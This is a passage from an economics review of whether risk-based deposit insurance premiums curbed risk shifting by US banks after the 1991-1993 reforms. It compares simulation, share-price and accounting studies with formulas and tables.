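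Calem and Rob based the bank's costs on data for 1984 to 1993 from US commercial banks with at least $300 million of assets and 6 percent capital at the end of 1984. Deposits cost 5.0 percent a year, including the basic insurance premium, and Treasury bills earned 6.0 percent. Shareholders valued a dollar received next year at 91 cents today.

The simulation of the risky loans covered 10,000 outcomes for a portfolio of 100 loans. In the main version, each loan had an 8 percent chance of default, and defaults tended to cluster when the economy was weak. The loans promised 11.3 percent but earned about 6.2 percent on average after losses. That was slightly more than Treasury bills earned, but with a small chance of a very large loss.

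With a flat premium and a 6 percent capital requirement, the model produces a U-shaped relationship between capital and risk. Banks with almost no capital put all their assets into risky loans because they have little left to lose and a big gain might save them. Banks with somewhat more capital are cautious because a loss would probably weaken them without closing them, and their owners would bear it. Banks at the required 6 percent have more capital to absorb losses and put about 40 percent of their assets into risky loans.

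Calem and Rob then added a surcharge of 5 basis points for any bank below the capital requirement, roughly the average difference under the 1993 schedule. A bank that met the requirement did not change its portfolio. But banks with capital between 1.0 and 2.6 percent of assets, which had kept at most 15 percent of their portfolios in risky loans, switched entirely to risky loans.

| Capital as a share of assets | Chance of failure within a year, flat premium | Chance of failure within a year, 5-point surcharge |
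|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.67% | 22.91% |
| 2.6% | 0.90% | 19.69% |

The surcharge encourages weak banks to gamble because it makes survival less profitable and adds a cost that the insurer absorbs if they fail. In an earlier version of the paper, Calem and Rob (1996) emphasized that the surcharge also uses up earnings a bank needs to rebuild its capital, which makes a slow, safe recovery harder.

Healthy banks ignore the surcharge because they pay it only if their risks turn out badly. If extra risk raises a bank's chance of falling below the requirement by 10 percentage points, a surcharge of 5 basis points lasting a year has an expected cost of half a basis point. The bank also avoids the surcharge if its losses are large enough to close it immediately. In principle, a healthy bank should still become slightly more cautious, but Calem and Rob found the effect too small to change its choice.

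The result for healthy banks seems fairly robust. It holds in both versions of the paper, even though the 1996 version used a different discount factor and included operating costs. It also held in 1997 when Calem and Rob made the risky loans riskier. But the two versions differ on whether strict risk-based capital requirements reduce risk.

I would put less weight on the size of the effect at weak banks.

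In one calibration, cutting the cost of deposits by 10 basis points led every undercapitalized bank to take as little risk as possible, while raising it by 5 basis points led more of them to take as much as possible. Such small changes in profit margins can reverse a bank's behaviour, so the jump in failure risk from 0.67 to 22.91 percent mostly reflects how close the simulated bank already was to switching. Nobody can measure real banks' margins and loan losses precisely enough to know how many are that close.

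The model also omits some restraints on weak banks. Under prompt corrective action, supervisors generally must close or take over the banks with the least capital within 90 days. Few banks were undercapitalized by the mid-1990s anyway. When Calem and Rob let owners add capital, the surcharge made them willing to do so at a wider range of capital levels. New capital lowers the chance of failure if a weak bank can raise it in time, which Calem and Rob call "a big 'if'".

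The sensitivity to profit margins suggests that it matters how an insurer widens the gap between premiums. Raising the rate for weak banks makes them less valuable to their owners. Cutting the rate for safe banks, as the FDIC did in 1995, gives every bank a more profitable position to protect or regain. Calem and Rob modelled a surcharge and a fall in deposit costs separately, so their results don't show what the two would do together. Competition could also force banks to pass much of a premium cut on to depositors and borrowers, leaving franchise values roughly unchanged.

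### Risks the insurer cannot see

The calculations so far for Merton's formula assume that the insurer can charge for a risk as soon as the bank takes it. Prescott (2002) argues in *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?* that risk-based premiums cannot control moral hazard by themselves, and that insurers also need supervisory examinations and payments that depend on how the bank's investments turn out.

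To see why, suppose that in the original gamble the insurer sets the premium first and cannot see which investment the bank then chooses. If it expects a gamble, it charges $5. The owners pay this either way, so they end up with $5 on average from the gamble and $2 from the safe loans. They gamble, and the premium turns out to be exactly fair. If the insurer instead expects safe loans and charges nothing, the owners average $10 from the gamble and get $7 from the safe loans, so they still gamble. Neither premium deters them because neither depends on which investment they choose.

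An examination can make the premium depend on the bank's choice. If examiners catch half of all gambles in time to charge for them, a surcharge of more than $6 has an expected cost of more than $3, which is enough to deter the bank from gambling. The less often examiners detect a risk, the larger the surcharge has to be.

The other remedy is to charge banks according to their results. Fines for large losses can't be collected from the owners of a failed bank, who have nothing left to pay with. *State-Contingent Bank Regulation With Unobserved Actions and Unobserved Characteristics* (Marshall and Prescott, 2002) finds that it can be better to fine banks for unusually high returns. In the example, only a gamble can produce assets worth $115. A $7 fine for that outcome would reduce the owners' average return from the gamble to $6.50, so they would choose the safe loans and never pay the fine.

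In practice, returns are harder to interpret because a bank may also do well by lending carefully. Marshall and Prescott consider good and bad banks whose quality the regulator cannot observe. Each bank chooses how much risk to take and how much effort to spend screening its loans, and the regulator sees only its deposits and its eventual return. In their numerical examples, the regulator offers a choice of contracts, and bad banks choose one with fines for very high returns. Good banks choose one with fines for lower returns, which are there to discourage bad banks from choosing the same contract. This controls risk much better than capital requirements alone, but good banks, and only good banks, are worse off than if the regulator could observe quality.

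Fining a bank for being very profitable would be hard to defend politically, and the result depends on regulators knowing the distribution of returns for each type of bank. *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) identifies a more general obstacle. It finds that an insurer in a competitive, deregulated market cannot get banks to reveal their risk truthfully by offering different premiums for different levels of capital, unless there is a subsidy linked to deposits or the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy. Laeven explains that the scheme can work if banks earn extra profits from subsidies or limits on competition. A premium that removes the whole subsidy may therefore also remove the profits that give banks a reason to report their risk truthfully.

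The FDIC's system already contained parts of both remedies. A bank's capital group changed with its results, although mainly after losses, when a surcharge is hardest to pay. Its supervisory rating could change earlier, but only after an examination, so a bank that became riskier just after one could keep its old premium for about a year. In the 95 percent example, that year is worth 19 basis points to the owners, more than two years of the full 8-point surcharge. Calem and Rob's model can't be used to estimate how much deterrence the ratings added, because its surcharge depends only on capital.

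## Did banks shift less risk to the insurer after 1993?

Studies that use share prices suggest that US banks shifted less risk to the FDIC after the reforms of the early 1990s, although weakly capitalized banks continued to shift risk. A study that uses banks' accounting data found that higher premiums were associated with more risk, but most of its data come from the years when premiums were flat-rate. Because the reforms applied to every insured bank at about the same time, all of these studies compare one period with another, which makes it easier to detect a change in risk than to identify its cause.

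### How the risk-shifting test works

Extra capital can cancel what a bank's owners gain from riskier assets. In the earlier example with deposits at 95 percent of assets, doubling volatility to 4 percent raised the insurance's value from 0.3 to 19 basis points. If the bank also cut its deposits to about 89.5 percent of assets, the value would stay at 0.3. Whether a bank with volatile assets is taking advantage of the insurer therefore depends on whether supervisors and creditors make it hold enough capital to offset the risk.

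Duan, Moreau and Sealey devised a statistical test of this in 1992, which Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2002), in *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting*, explain step by step. The first step is to estimate the market value and volatility of a bank's assets. Most loans have no market price, but a listed bank's shares do. The owners receive whatever the assets are worth beyond the debts, and nothing if the assets are worth less, so their shares work like an option to buy the assets for the amount of the debts. With a one-year horizon, this gives two equations:

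E = V × Φ(x) − ρB × Φ(x − σ)

σ = σ_E × E ÷ [V × Φ(x)]

where x = [ln(V/ρB) + σ²/2] ÷ σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Market value of the bank's shares |
| σ_E | Annual volatility of the shares |
| B | Face value of the bank's debts, including deposits |
| V | Market value of the bank's assets (unknown) |
| σ | Annual volatility of the assets (unknown) |
| ρ | Share of the debts that the assets must cover before supervisors step in |

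A computer solves the two equations for the two unknowns. For a healthy bank, Φ(x) is close to 1, so asset volatility is roughly share volatility times the shares' value as a fraction of assets. If the shares are worth 6 percent of the assets and have a volatility of 30 percent, asset volatility is about 1.8 percent.

The second step is to put these estimates into Merton's put-option formula, which gives g, the value of the insurance per dollar of deposits. The third is to estimate how leverage and the value of the insurance change with volatility:

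B/V = a₀ + a × σ

g = b₀ + b × σ

If a is negative, banks hold more capital when their assets are more volatile. The coefficient b shows whether they hold enough, because it combines two effects:

b = direct effect of volatility on g + (a × effect of leverage on g)

If b is positive, the insurance still becomes more valuable as the bank takes more risk, whereas a zero or negative b means the extra capital has removed that whole gain.

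With a risk-based premium, the owners may pay for some of that increase, so a positive b alone no longer proves that a bank is shifting risk. The right comparison is between b and the extra premium a more volatile bank has to pay, which was zero for a bank that stayed in category 1A.

### Risk shifting from 1985 to 1994

Hovakimian and Kane (1996), in *Risk-Shifting by Federally Insured Commercial Banks*, applied the test to 124 listed banks, using 4,227 quarterly observations from 1985 to 1994. They set ρ at 0.97, which assumes that supervisors let the owners keep control until the assets fell below 97 percent of the debts. The insurance was worth 0.3 basis points or less in half of the observations, but the average was 10 basis points and the highest value was 488. As in Pennacchi's sample, a small number of banks accounted for most of the insurer's exposure.

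When Hovakimian and Kane pooled all the banks, they gave each bank and each quarter its own baseline. They also estimated separate effects for the tenth of observations with the highest leverage in the previous quarter. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-percentage-point rise in asset volatility.

| Observations | Change in debts as a share of assets | Change in value of insurance |
|---|---|---|
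| All | −0.69 points | 0.4 basis points (not significant) |
| Lower 90% by leverage | −0.75 points | 0.3 basis points (not significant) |
| Top 10% by leverage | +0.29 points | 2.7 basis points (significant) |

Most banks added capital as their assets became more volatile, and the value of their insurance hardly changed. At the most indebted banks, however, leverage rose along with volatility, so they became riskier in both respects. This fits the theory that owners with little left to lose have the strongest reason to take risks.

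The average gain of 2.7 basis points from an extra percentage point of asset volatility is close to the 3-basis-point premium step between neighbouring risk categories in 1993. A single step could therefore have offset the gain, provided that supervisors noticed the change and moved the bank down a category. But one percentage point is a large increase when average asset volatility is only 2.5 percent. The gain also grows quickly at banks close to insolvency, which the average does not show.

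The results for individual banks depend heavily on the method. In a simple regression of leverage on volatility, the relationship was significantly negative at 33 of the 124 banks and positive at none. But this regression is biased towards finding discipline, because the first step of the test uses leverage to calculate asset volatility. If a bank's shares fall from 6 to 5 percent of its assets while share volatility stays at 30 percent, leverage rises and the calculation automatically lowers measured asset volatility from 1.8 to 1.5 percent. After rearranging the equation to remove this bias, Hovakimian and Kane found a significantly negative relationship at only 5 banks and a positive one at 12.

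They concluded that restraints on risk were weak. That seems too strong for the whole sample, since the pooled results clearly show most banks adding capital. The conclusion is better supported for the weakest banks.

The value of insurance rose significantly with volatility at five of the 124 banks tested. Testing that many banks at the 5 percent level would produce roughly three to six such results by chance, but four of the five were far too strong to be likely flukes. A few banks probably did shift risk to the insurer for years. Hovakimian and Kane's figure of about 5 percent of banks is a reasonable description of the sample, but it shouldn't be applied to all US banks.

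There is also some evidence that discipline had weakened since the previous decade. Duan, Moreau and Sealey studied 30 large banks from 1976 to 1986 and found a significantly negative relationship between leverage and volatility at 28 of them. Hovakimian and Kane ran the simple regression on 20 of those 28 banks for 1985 to 1994 and found the relationship at only four. The arithmetic bias affects both periods, so it can't easily explain the difference.

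The 1996 paper provides little evidence about risk-based premiums because it pools all ten years, and only 23 percent of the observations come from 1993 and 1994. The published version, *Effectiveness of capital regulation at US commercial banks, 1985 to 1994* (Hovakimian and Kane, 2000), examined the reforms' effect more directly. It found that capital discipline did not prevent large banks from shifting risk over the period, and that the 1991 legislation improved control but did not make it complete. However, those reforms included prompt corrective action as well as the new premiums, and the sample includes only two years of risk-based pricing.

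### Longer evidence from after the reforms

Chang and Ho (2017) used many more years of data in *Risk-Shifting Behavior at Commercial Banks with Different Deposit Insurance Assessments*. They compared banks' behaviour before and after the FDIC adopted risk-based premiums, treating 1992 to 2008 as the risk-based period. Risk shifting fell significantly after the change but remained a problem, especially at banks with less capital or higher premiums. Larger banks did not shift more risk than smaller ones.

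Chang and Ho's finding looks more favourable to the reform than Hovakimian and Kane's, but the two are mostly compatible. Both studies found that risk shifting improved after the 1991 law and that weakly capitalized banks remained the main concern. Hovakimian and Kane emphasized that risk shifting continued, while Chang and Ho emphasized that it declined. Chang and Ho's longer sample also gave them a better chance of detecting a gradual change, since supervisors needed time to apply the new rules and banks needed time to raise capital.

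The studies disagree mainly about the cause. Chang and Ho credit risk-based premiums, while Hovakimian and Kane refer to the 1991 reforms as a whole. An earlier version of Chang and Ho's paper, presented at a 2011 conference as *Risk-Shifting Behavior at Commercial Banks under Different Deposit Insurance Systems*, described the same comparison as one of banks before and after risk-based capital requirements. Those requirements and the new premiums arrived so close together that one before-and-after comparison can be used to study either.

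The timing of the premiums also makes it doubtful that they explain the whole decline. Chang and Ho note that the system did not price risk effectively in the early 2000s, when more than 90 percent of insured banks paid nothing. The prospect of leaving 1A may still have deterred some of those banks, but an initial increase of 3 basis points seems unlikely to have produced a large and lasting fall in risk shifting. Chang and Ho also date the new system to 1992, although it began in January 1993, so their risk-based period includes a year in which every bank still paid a flat rate.

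Their finding about higher-premium banks is hard to interpret. It could mean that the surcharges were too small to deter weak banks, or even that they encouraged gambling, as in Calem and Rob's model. But because riskier banks are charged higher premiums, higher-premium banks would shift more risk than others even if the premiums correctly identified risky banks without changing their behavior.

Other studies also find a change in the early 1990s. Flannery and Rangan (2004) found no evidence that large US banks with more volatile assets had more capital, measured at market value, before 1994. From 1994 the relationship was strong. They attribute much of the change to creditors and other business partners, who had more reason to watch a bank's risk once they became less confident of a government rescue. Jokipii, in *Capital Buffer and Risk Adjustments in BHCs*, found that the relationship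 between changes in capital and changes in risk shifted significantly around 1993.

Flannery and Rangan's explanation could hold even if premiums had no effect. Uninsured lenders could demand a much higher interest rate from a risky bank or refuse to lend to it, so a surcharge of 3 basis points was weak discipline by comparison.

*Risk shifting in the US banking system* (Duran and Lozano-Vivas, 2014) uses a different method on data from 1998 to 2011 and reports risk shifting both over the whole period and before the 2008 crisis. The data begin five years after the reform, so they can show that risk shifting persisted but not whether it was lower than before the reform.

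### Did higher premiums lead to more risk?

A higher premium could also increase risk, because a bank aiming for a particular return may offset the cost by choosing riskier assets with higher expected returns. Karels and Weber (2004), in *Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, tested this idea with the accounts of more than 10,000 banks a year from 1972 to 1995, when the average premium, after credits, ranged from 3.3 to 24.4 basis points.

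Few of these banks had listed shares, so Karels and Weber measured risk by comparing similar banks' profits. They ranked the banks by size each year and divided them into 20 equal groups, or portfolios. For each portfolio they calculated the coefficient of variation of return on assets:

Risk = standard deviation of return on assets among the banks ÷ average return on assets

This produced 480 observations, one for each portfolio in each year. The measure captures how much profits differ between banks of similar size in the same year, which is not quite the same as risk. If every bank in a portfolio made the same risky loans and did well that year, the portfolio would look safe.

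Profits, risk, lending and deposits all affect each other. A bank that makes more loans may need more deposits, for example, and a riskier bank may earn more. Karels and Weber therefore estimated four equations together, one for each of these outcomes. In simplified form, the equation for risk was:

Risk = c₀ + c₁ × return on assets + c₂ × (loans ÷ assets) + c₃ × last year's premium + other factors

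The other factors included interest rates, capital, provisions for bad loans, bank size and whether risk-based capital standards were in force. The coefficient c₃ measures only the direct effect of the premium. A higher premium might also change profits or lending, which would then change risk, so Karels and Weber combined the four equations to calculate a total effect. In a second version of the model, they added a fifth equation to explain capital.

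| Effect on risk | Four equations, direct | Four equations, total | Five equations, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium higher by 1 basis point | +24.0 | +12.2 | +8.0 |
| Risk-based capital standards in force | −258 | −191 (not significant) | −113 |

Karels and Weber concluded that higher premiums had increased risk, and suggested raising premiums when banks are profitable instead of during a crisis. The evidence that higher premiums increased risk is weak, but the advice is sensible for other reasons.

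The estimated effect of premiums seems too large. The premium rose from 8.3 basis points in 1989 to 23 in 1992. The total effect in the four-equation model implies that this increase should have raised the risk measure by about 179 points, which is as high as the highest value in the data. The same model estimates that risk-based capital standards lowered the measure by 191 points, roughly canceling the increase. In the five-equation model, the two effects are about 118 and 113 points, so they roughly cancel again. High premiums and the new capital standards were in force together in the early 1990s, so the model may not have separated their effects.

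Some of the other results make little sense as effects of the premium. In the four-equation model, a 10-basis-point increase in the premium raises the average return on assets by 0.25 percentage points, which is large compared with the whole-period average of 0.83 percent. It also raises time and savings deposits by almost 10 percentage points as a share of liabilities, although a premium on deposits should make them less attractive. And it has no significant total effect on the share of assets in loans, although more lending is one of the main ways a bank would be expected to take more risk. It is more likely that the model attributed to the premium some of the recovery in profits in the early 1990s, when the premium was high.

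The risk measure is also unreliable when profits are close to zero. If a portfolio's average return is slightly negative, dividing by it gives a large negative number, which counts as extremely safe in the model. The lowest value in the data is −8,061. These cases came from small banks in the mid to late 1980s, when many banks were in trouble and premiums were still fairly low, so they could create a false link between low premiums and low risk. Karels and Weber removed the extreme cases and, separately, the four portfolios of the smallest banks, and report that neither change significantly affected the results. But when they removed the two portfolios of the largest banks, the total effect of the premium became insignificant in the four-equation model and only weakly significant in the other.

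The number of observations is also misleading. All 20 portfolios had the same premium in a given year, so the 480 observations contain only 24 yearly premiums, several of them identical. Anything else that happened in the high-premium years could explain the result.

The main limitation of Karels and Weber's study for judging risk-based pricing is that it used the industry's average premium. Only the 1993 and 1994 rates come from the risk-based system, and even for those years the data don't distinguish between a bank that paid 23 basis points and one that paid 31. The study therefore tests whether charging every bank more makes banks riskier, but it can't show whether charging a risky bank more than a safe one makes the risky bank safer.

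If Karels and Weber are right about costs, the 1995 cut in safe banks' premiums should have made those banks more cautious even if the wider range of premiums had no effect. Any fall in risk that the other studies find after 1995 could therefore come from lower premiums rather than from tying premiums to risk.

### The effect of a strong economy

Banks did well for most of the decade after 1993, and this alone would have reduced the risk shifting measured by the share-price test. Rising profits and share prices increase a bank's capital at market values, and a well-capitalized bank gains almost nothing from extra volatility. The coefficient b can therefore fall almost to zero even if supervisors, creditors and managers respond to risk as they did before.

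The increase in capital was large. Flannery and Rangan report that by the end of the 1990s big US banks had more capital than at any time in over 50 years. Some of the increase may have been a response to the reforms, and that part is a real improvement. But the test gives the same result whether a bank raised capital because of its premium, because of capital rules or because its share price rose. Chang and Ho's sample has less of this problem because it includes the 2001 recession and the start of the 2008 crisis, but most of its years were still good ones for banks.

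Flannery and Rangan's own finding is harder to explain by prosperity. A boom should raise capital at safe and risky banks alike, but they found that riskier banks began to hold more capital than others. The arithmetic link between leverage and measured volatility could produce this pattern, but the pattern should then have appeared before 1994 too. Their finding is probably the best evidence that banks' behaviour really changed, though it doesn't show that premiums were the reason.

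The share-price studies also leave out most banks. Hovakimian and Kane's 124 banks had median assets of $6.9 billion, while most of the 10,000 or more U.S. banks were far smaller and had no listed shares. A small bank that relies almost entirely on insured deposits has few creditors with a reason to watch it, so premiums might matter more for such banks. Hovakimian and Kane required at least four years of continuous data, which excluded banks that failed quickly. Because failures were much more common before 1993, the exclusion probably makes the earlier period look safer than it was and understates the improvement.

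Hovakimian and Kane kept ρ, their assumption about supervisors' patience, at 0.97 throughout, although prompt corrective action was supposed to make supervisors less patient with failing banks. If it did, the model overstates the value of insurance after the reform and so also understates the improvement.

Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven applied the test to 390 banks in 56 countries between 1991 and 1999, which avoids relying on a single change in one economy. In countries without formal deposit insurance, an extra percentage point of asset volatility raised the value of government protection by 16 basis points. The increase was 23 basis points in countries that had formal insurance but none of three safeguards: risk-based premiums, limits on coverage, and coinsurance, which makes depositors bear part of any loss. In countries with all three, extra volatility slightly reduced the value of the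 insurance.

Risk-based premiums were associated with less risk shifting even after allowing for coverage limits and coinsurance. But countries that adopt risk-based premiums may already have better supervision. When Hovakimian and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect of risk-based premiums on the value of insurance was no longer statistically significant, while the effects of coverage limits and coinsurance still were. The adjustment cut the sample by more than half, which made any effect harder to detect. Among countries that introduced deposit insurance during the 1990s, the effect of risk-based premiums was not significant either.

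## Can the effect of premiums be separated from other reforms?

The effect of premiums can be separated from that of other reforms only to a limited extent. Between the end of 1990 and the end of 1993, four other changes to US banking rules gave banks reasons to hold more capital or take less risk. The evidence suggests that these changes mattered more than premiums did, at least for large banks, but no study of the period can measure how much of the improvement each one caused.

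| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| End of 1990 | Interim risk-based capital rules require total capital of 7.25 percent of risk-weighted assets |
| December 1991 | The 1991 Act becomes law and limits rescues of uninsured creditors |
| December 1992 | Prompt corrective action takes effect, and the risk-based capital minimum rises to 8 percent |
| January 1993 | Risk-based premiums begin |
| 1993 | A budget law puts depositors ahead of a failed bank's other creditors |

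Two of these changes gave creditors a reason to charge risky banks more. Before the reforms, the FDIC often sold a failed large bank whole, which protected bondholders and large depositors as well as insured depositors. The 1991 Act made such sales harder to arrange. The 1993 law then exposed bondholders and trading partners to more of the loss in states that did not already pay depositors before other creditors.

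Cull, Senbet and Sorge (2004), in *Deposit Insurance and Bank Intermediation in the Long Run*, use a model that shows why it is hard to tell these pressures apart. A bank owes its depositors F. It can invest safely and end the year with assets worth I, or gamble and end with H if it succeeds and less than F if it fails. The owners gamble if:

q × (H − F − ρ) > I − F

Suppose a bank owes $95 and can choose a safe investment that yields $100 or a risky one that yields $115 if it succeeds. With no extra cost, the owners choose the risky one whenever its chance of success is above 25 percent. If choosing it carries an extra cost of $2, that threshold rises to about 28 percent. The effect on the owners is the same whether the $2 comes from uninsured creditors, supervisors or a premium, so a researcher who sees only that the bank became more cautious can't tell which was responsible.

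### One set of thresholds, two penalties

Premiums overlap especially closely with prompt corrective action because both use the same capital thresholds. A bank that fell below the "adequately capitalized" standard paid a higher premium and also had to submit a capital restoration plan, limit its growth and stay out of new lines of business. If its capital fell further, it faced limits on the interest it could pay depositors and on its dealings with affiliated companies. The 90-day deadline for closing a bank or taking it over applied once its tangible equity fell to 2 percent of assets.

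These restrictions probably cost most banks more than the surcharge did. In 1993, a bank with $500 million of deposits paid $300,000 a year more in category 3A than in 1A. If the same bank had planned to add $50 million of loans that earned 1 percent after all costs, a ban on growth would have cost it $500,000 a year, before counting the other restrictions or the risk of closure.

Higher premiums and mandatory restrictions did not always coincide. A bank that slipped from well capitalized to adequately capitalized paid 3 basis points more but faced few mandatory restrictions. The same was true of a well-capitalized bank whose supervisory rating fell from 2 to 3. In principle, researchers could look for the effect of premiums in these two groups, but a worse rating also brings other pressure from supervisors, who can move a bank into a lower capital category if they think it is operating unsafely.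 An adequately capitalized bank also has a reason to rebuild its capital even without a surcharge, because one bad year could subject it to the restrictions.

### What prompt corrective action seems to have done

Banks' capital rose quickly after the 1991 Act. Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, report that commercial banks' equity grew by more than $65 billion, or 28 percent, between the end of 1991 and the end of 1993. As a share of assets, it rose from 6.75 to 8.01 percent. They also sorted banks into the Act's capital categories:

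| | End of 1991 | End of 1992 | End of 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-capitalized banks | 10,725 | 10,989 | 10,752 |
| Their share of all bank assets | 43.3% | 87.5% | 96.2% |
| Adequately capitalized banks | 807 | 335 | 171 |
| Undercapitalized banks (all three groups) | 388 | 142 | 48 |

About 90 percent of banks were already well capitalized at the end of 1991, but they held less than half of all assets. The banks that moved into that category later were mostly large, and most of the movement came in 1992, while every bank still paid a flat premium. Banks may have been preparing for the new premiums, which the FDIC proposed in May 1992. But prompt corrective action did not take effect until December 1992 either, so the timing alone doesn't favour one explanation over the other. Prompt corrective action has more in its favour because it carried much heavier penalties, which banks had known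 were coming since December 1991.

By the end of 1992, about 96 percent of commercial banks were well capitalized, yet according to the American Bankers Association, only 60 percent of the industry was in category 1A in 1993. Most of the rest must have been outside 1A because of their supervisory ratings, so their later move into 1A came mainly from better ratings. Unlike prompt corrective action, premiums directly rewarded better ratings, but many ratings would probably have improved in the recovery anyway.

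To find out whether the rules caused banks to change, Aggarwal and Jacques studied 2,552 commercial banks with at least $100 million of assets. They used 1991 as a control year and compared it with 1992 and 1993. Since banks choose their capital and their risk together, the model has one equation for each. In simplified form, the equation for risk is:

Change in risk = c₀ + c₁ × (adequately capitalized) + c₂ × (undercapitalized) + c₃ × change in capital + c₄ × last year's risk + other factors

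Each term in brackets equals 1 if the bank is in that group and 0 otherwise, so c₁ and c₂ measure how weaker banks differ from well-capitalized ones. The capital equation is similar but also includes the bank's income and allows weaker banks to adjust their capital at a different speed.

Aggarwal and Jacques found that banks forced to hold more capital chose safer assets, whereas some earlier theory predicted that they would compensate by choosing riskier ones. The table shows how weaker banks changed each year compared with well-capitalized ones, in percentage points. The capital figures come from applying Aggarwal and Jacques's coefficients to an adequately capitalized bank that began the year with capital of 6 percent of assets and an undercapitalized bank that began with 4 percent.

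| | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio, adequately capitalized | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Capital ratio, undercapitalized | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Risk-weighted assets as a share of all assets, adequately capitalized | +3.7 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Risk-weighted assets as a share of all assets, undercapitalized | +3.7 | −1.6 | −3.7 |

Weaker banks were moving into riskier assets in 1991 and out of them a year later, but this change depends on how risk is measured. When Aggarwal and Jacques used bad loans instead of risk-weighted assets, most of the effects disappeared. Undercapitalized banks still reduced their bad loans in 1993, by 0.6 percent of assets relative to well-capitalized banks, but adequately capitalized banks had slightly more bad loans in 1992.

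The new international capital rules also measured risk-weighted assets. A bank short of capital could meet the 8 percent minimum by swapping business loans for government bonds, which count for less in the calculation. One would therefore expect the capital rules alone to produce the shift away from risk-weighted assets. Aggarwal and Jacques acknowledge in a note that these rules and other parts of the 1991 Act make it difficult to isolate the effect of prompt corrective action.

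In 1993, every bank classified as adequately capitalized also paid at least 3 basis points more than the minimum premium, so no statistical technique can separate the effect of the classification from the effect of the surcharge. The results for 1992 are more informative because no bank was paying a surcharge yet. Most of the change in adequately capitalized banks had appeared by then, which suggests that the surcharge added little, though some banks may have been anticipating it.

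Profits also affected how much banks raised their capital. In the 1992 estimates, a bank with a return on assets one percentage point higher raised its capital ratio by about 0.55 points more. Because of the recovery, regulators also hardly used prompt corrective action at first. American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant* reports an earlier prediction that the rules would affect 325 institutions with $230 billion of assets. Less than 1 percent of banks, with about 0.7 percent of bank assets, were actually undercapitalized.

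The financial crisis was a harder test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, counts more than 300 failures of insured institutions from 2007, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Prompt corrective action could have persuaded banks to hold more capital in 1993 even if it did too little to contain losses fifteen years later. But its record in the crisis is a reason not to credit it with all the improvement of the 1990s.

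### Why large banks built up so much capital

Bank capital kept rising long after the new rules were in place. Flannery and Rangan (2004), in *What Caused the Bank Capital Build-up of the 1990s?*, followed the 100 largest US bank holding companies from 1986 to 2001. On average, the market value of these companies' shares rose from 5.8 percent of assets in 1990 to 17.5 percent in 2001. Flannery and Rangan considered three explanations: high profits and rising share prices, pressure from supervisors, and pressure from creditors who no longer expected a government rescue.

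Their model assumes that each bank has a target capital ratio, which depends on its risk, earnings, size and other characteristics, and that it closes part of the gap each year:

Capital ratio = λ × target + (1 − λ) × last year's ratio + effect of share-price changes

On average, banks closed about 53 percent of the gap in a year (λ = 0.53). The next table shows how much the target changes when the volatility of a bank's assets is one percentage point higher. These estimates support the finding, mentioned earlier, that riskier banks began to hold more capital than other banks in 1994.

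| Period | Change in target capital ratio |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| 1990–1993 | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| 1994–1997 | +1.7 points |
| 1998–2001 | +2.5 points |

Flannery and Rangan then used these estimates to explain the rise in the average capital ratio from 8.0 percent in 1986–1989 to 17.7 percent in 1998–2001. Converted into percentage points, their breakdown is:

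| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Stronger response to risk, at the original level of risk | +5.1 |
| Higher risk, at the original response | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Higher risk and stronger response combined | +13.9 |
| Higher earnings | +0.3 |
| Other adjustments, including bank size and changes in the sample | −6.4 |
| Total predicted by the model | +10.2 |
| Actual change | +9.7 |

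Earnings contributed little to the increase, which is evidence against the idea that banks simply let profits accumulate. Banks were also buying back shares and issuing long-term debt in the later 1990s, which suggests they were trying to offset part of the effect of rising share prices. But the breakdown is imprecise, because the largest item exceeds the whole increase and the items match the total only after a large negative adjustment.

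The model's measure of risk also has a weakness. To avoid the arithmetic link between leverage and measured volatility, Flannery and Rangan predicted each bank's volatility from conditions in the stock, Treasury and corporate bond markets and from bank characteristics such as size and earnings. Because market conditions were the same for every bank in a given year, the predictions may capture changes over time better than differences between banks. In the late 1990s, markets were volatile and share prices were high. The link between risk and capital is therefore less certain than it appears from the figures.

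If the link is real, premiums are an unlikely cause. Adding capital could lower a bank's premium only until the bank reached the well-capitalized threshold of 10 percent of risk-weighted assets, and by 1994 these companies averaged 13.8 percent. A bank might hold extra capital to avoid falling below a threshold, and a riskier bank would then need a larger margin. But Flannery and Rangan found no significant relationship between a bank's risk and its margin above the regulatory minimum in any period. They were testing the effect of supervisory pressure, but the result is also evidence against premiums as the cause, since the premium categories used the same accounting measures of capital.

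The timing also fits pressure from creditors better than it fits premiums. Among the 20 largest companies, capital did not respond significantly to risk until 1998–2001, while the other 80 responded from 1994. Flannery and Rangan suggest that creditors took longer to believe that the government would let the very largest banks fail. Premiums can't easily explain the delay, because they followed the same schedule for banks of every size and most banks were paying nothing by 1998. None of this rules out an effect of premiums on small banks.

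### What bank share prices reveal

Another way to separate the effect of premiums from that of other reforms is to look at bank share prices on days when investors learned something about premiums. Price movements on those days are less likely to reflect capital rules or the economy. Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian (1998), in *The impact of risk-based premiums on FDIC-insured institutions*, applied this method to news from 1991 and 1992 that made risk-based premiums more or less likely. According to Shoukry's summary, shareholders of healthy, well-capitalized banks gained from news that made the premiums more likely, while shareholders of risky banks lost.

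So investors thought the premiums would matter to banks' owners, even though many critics considered the range too narrow. But share prices can respond to a transfer of money even if no bank changes its behaviour. Suppose investors expect a bank to pay an extra 8 basis points of deposits a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the surcharge has a present value of about 30 basis points. If the bank's shares are worth 5 percent of its deposits, their price should fall by about 6 percent before tax. A surcharge of 3 basis points would lower the price by about 2 percent.

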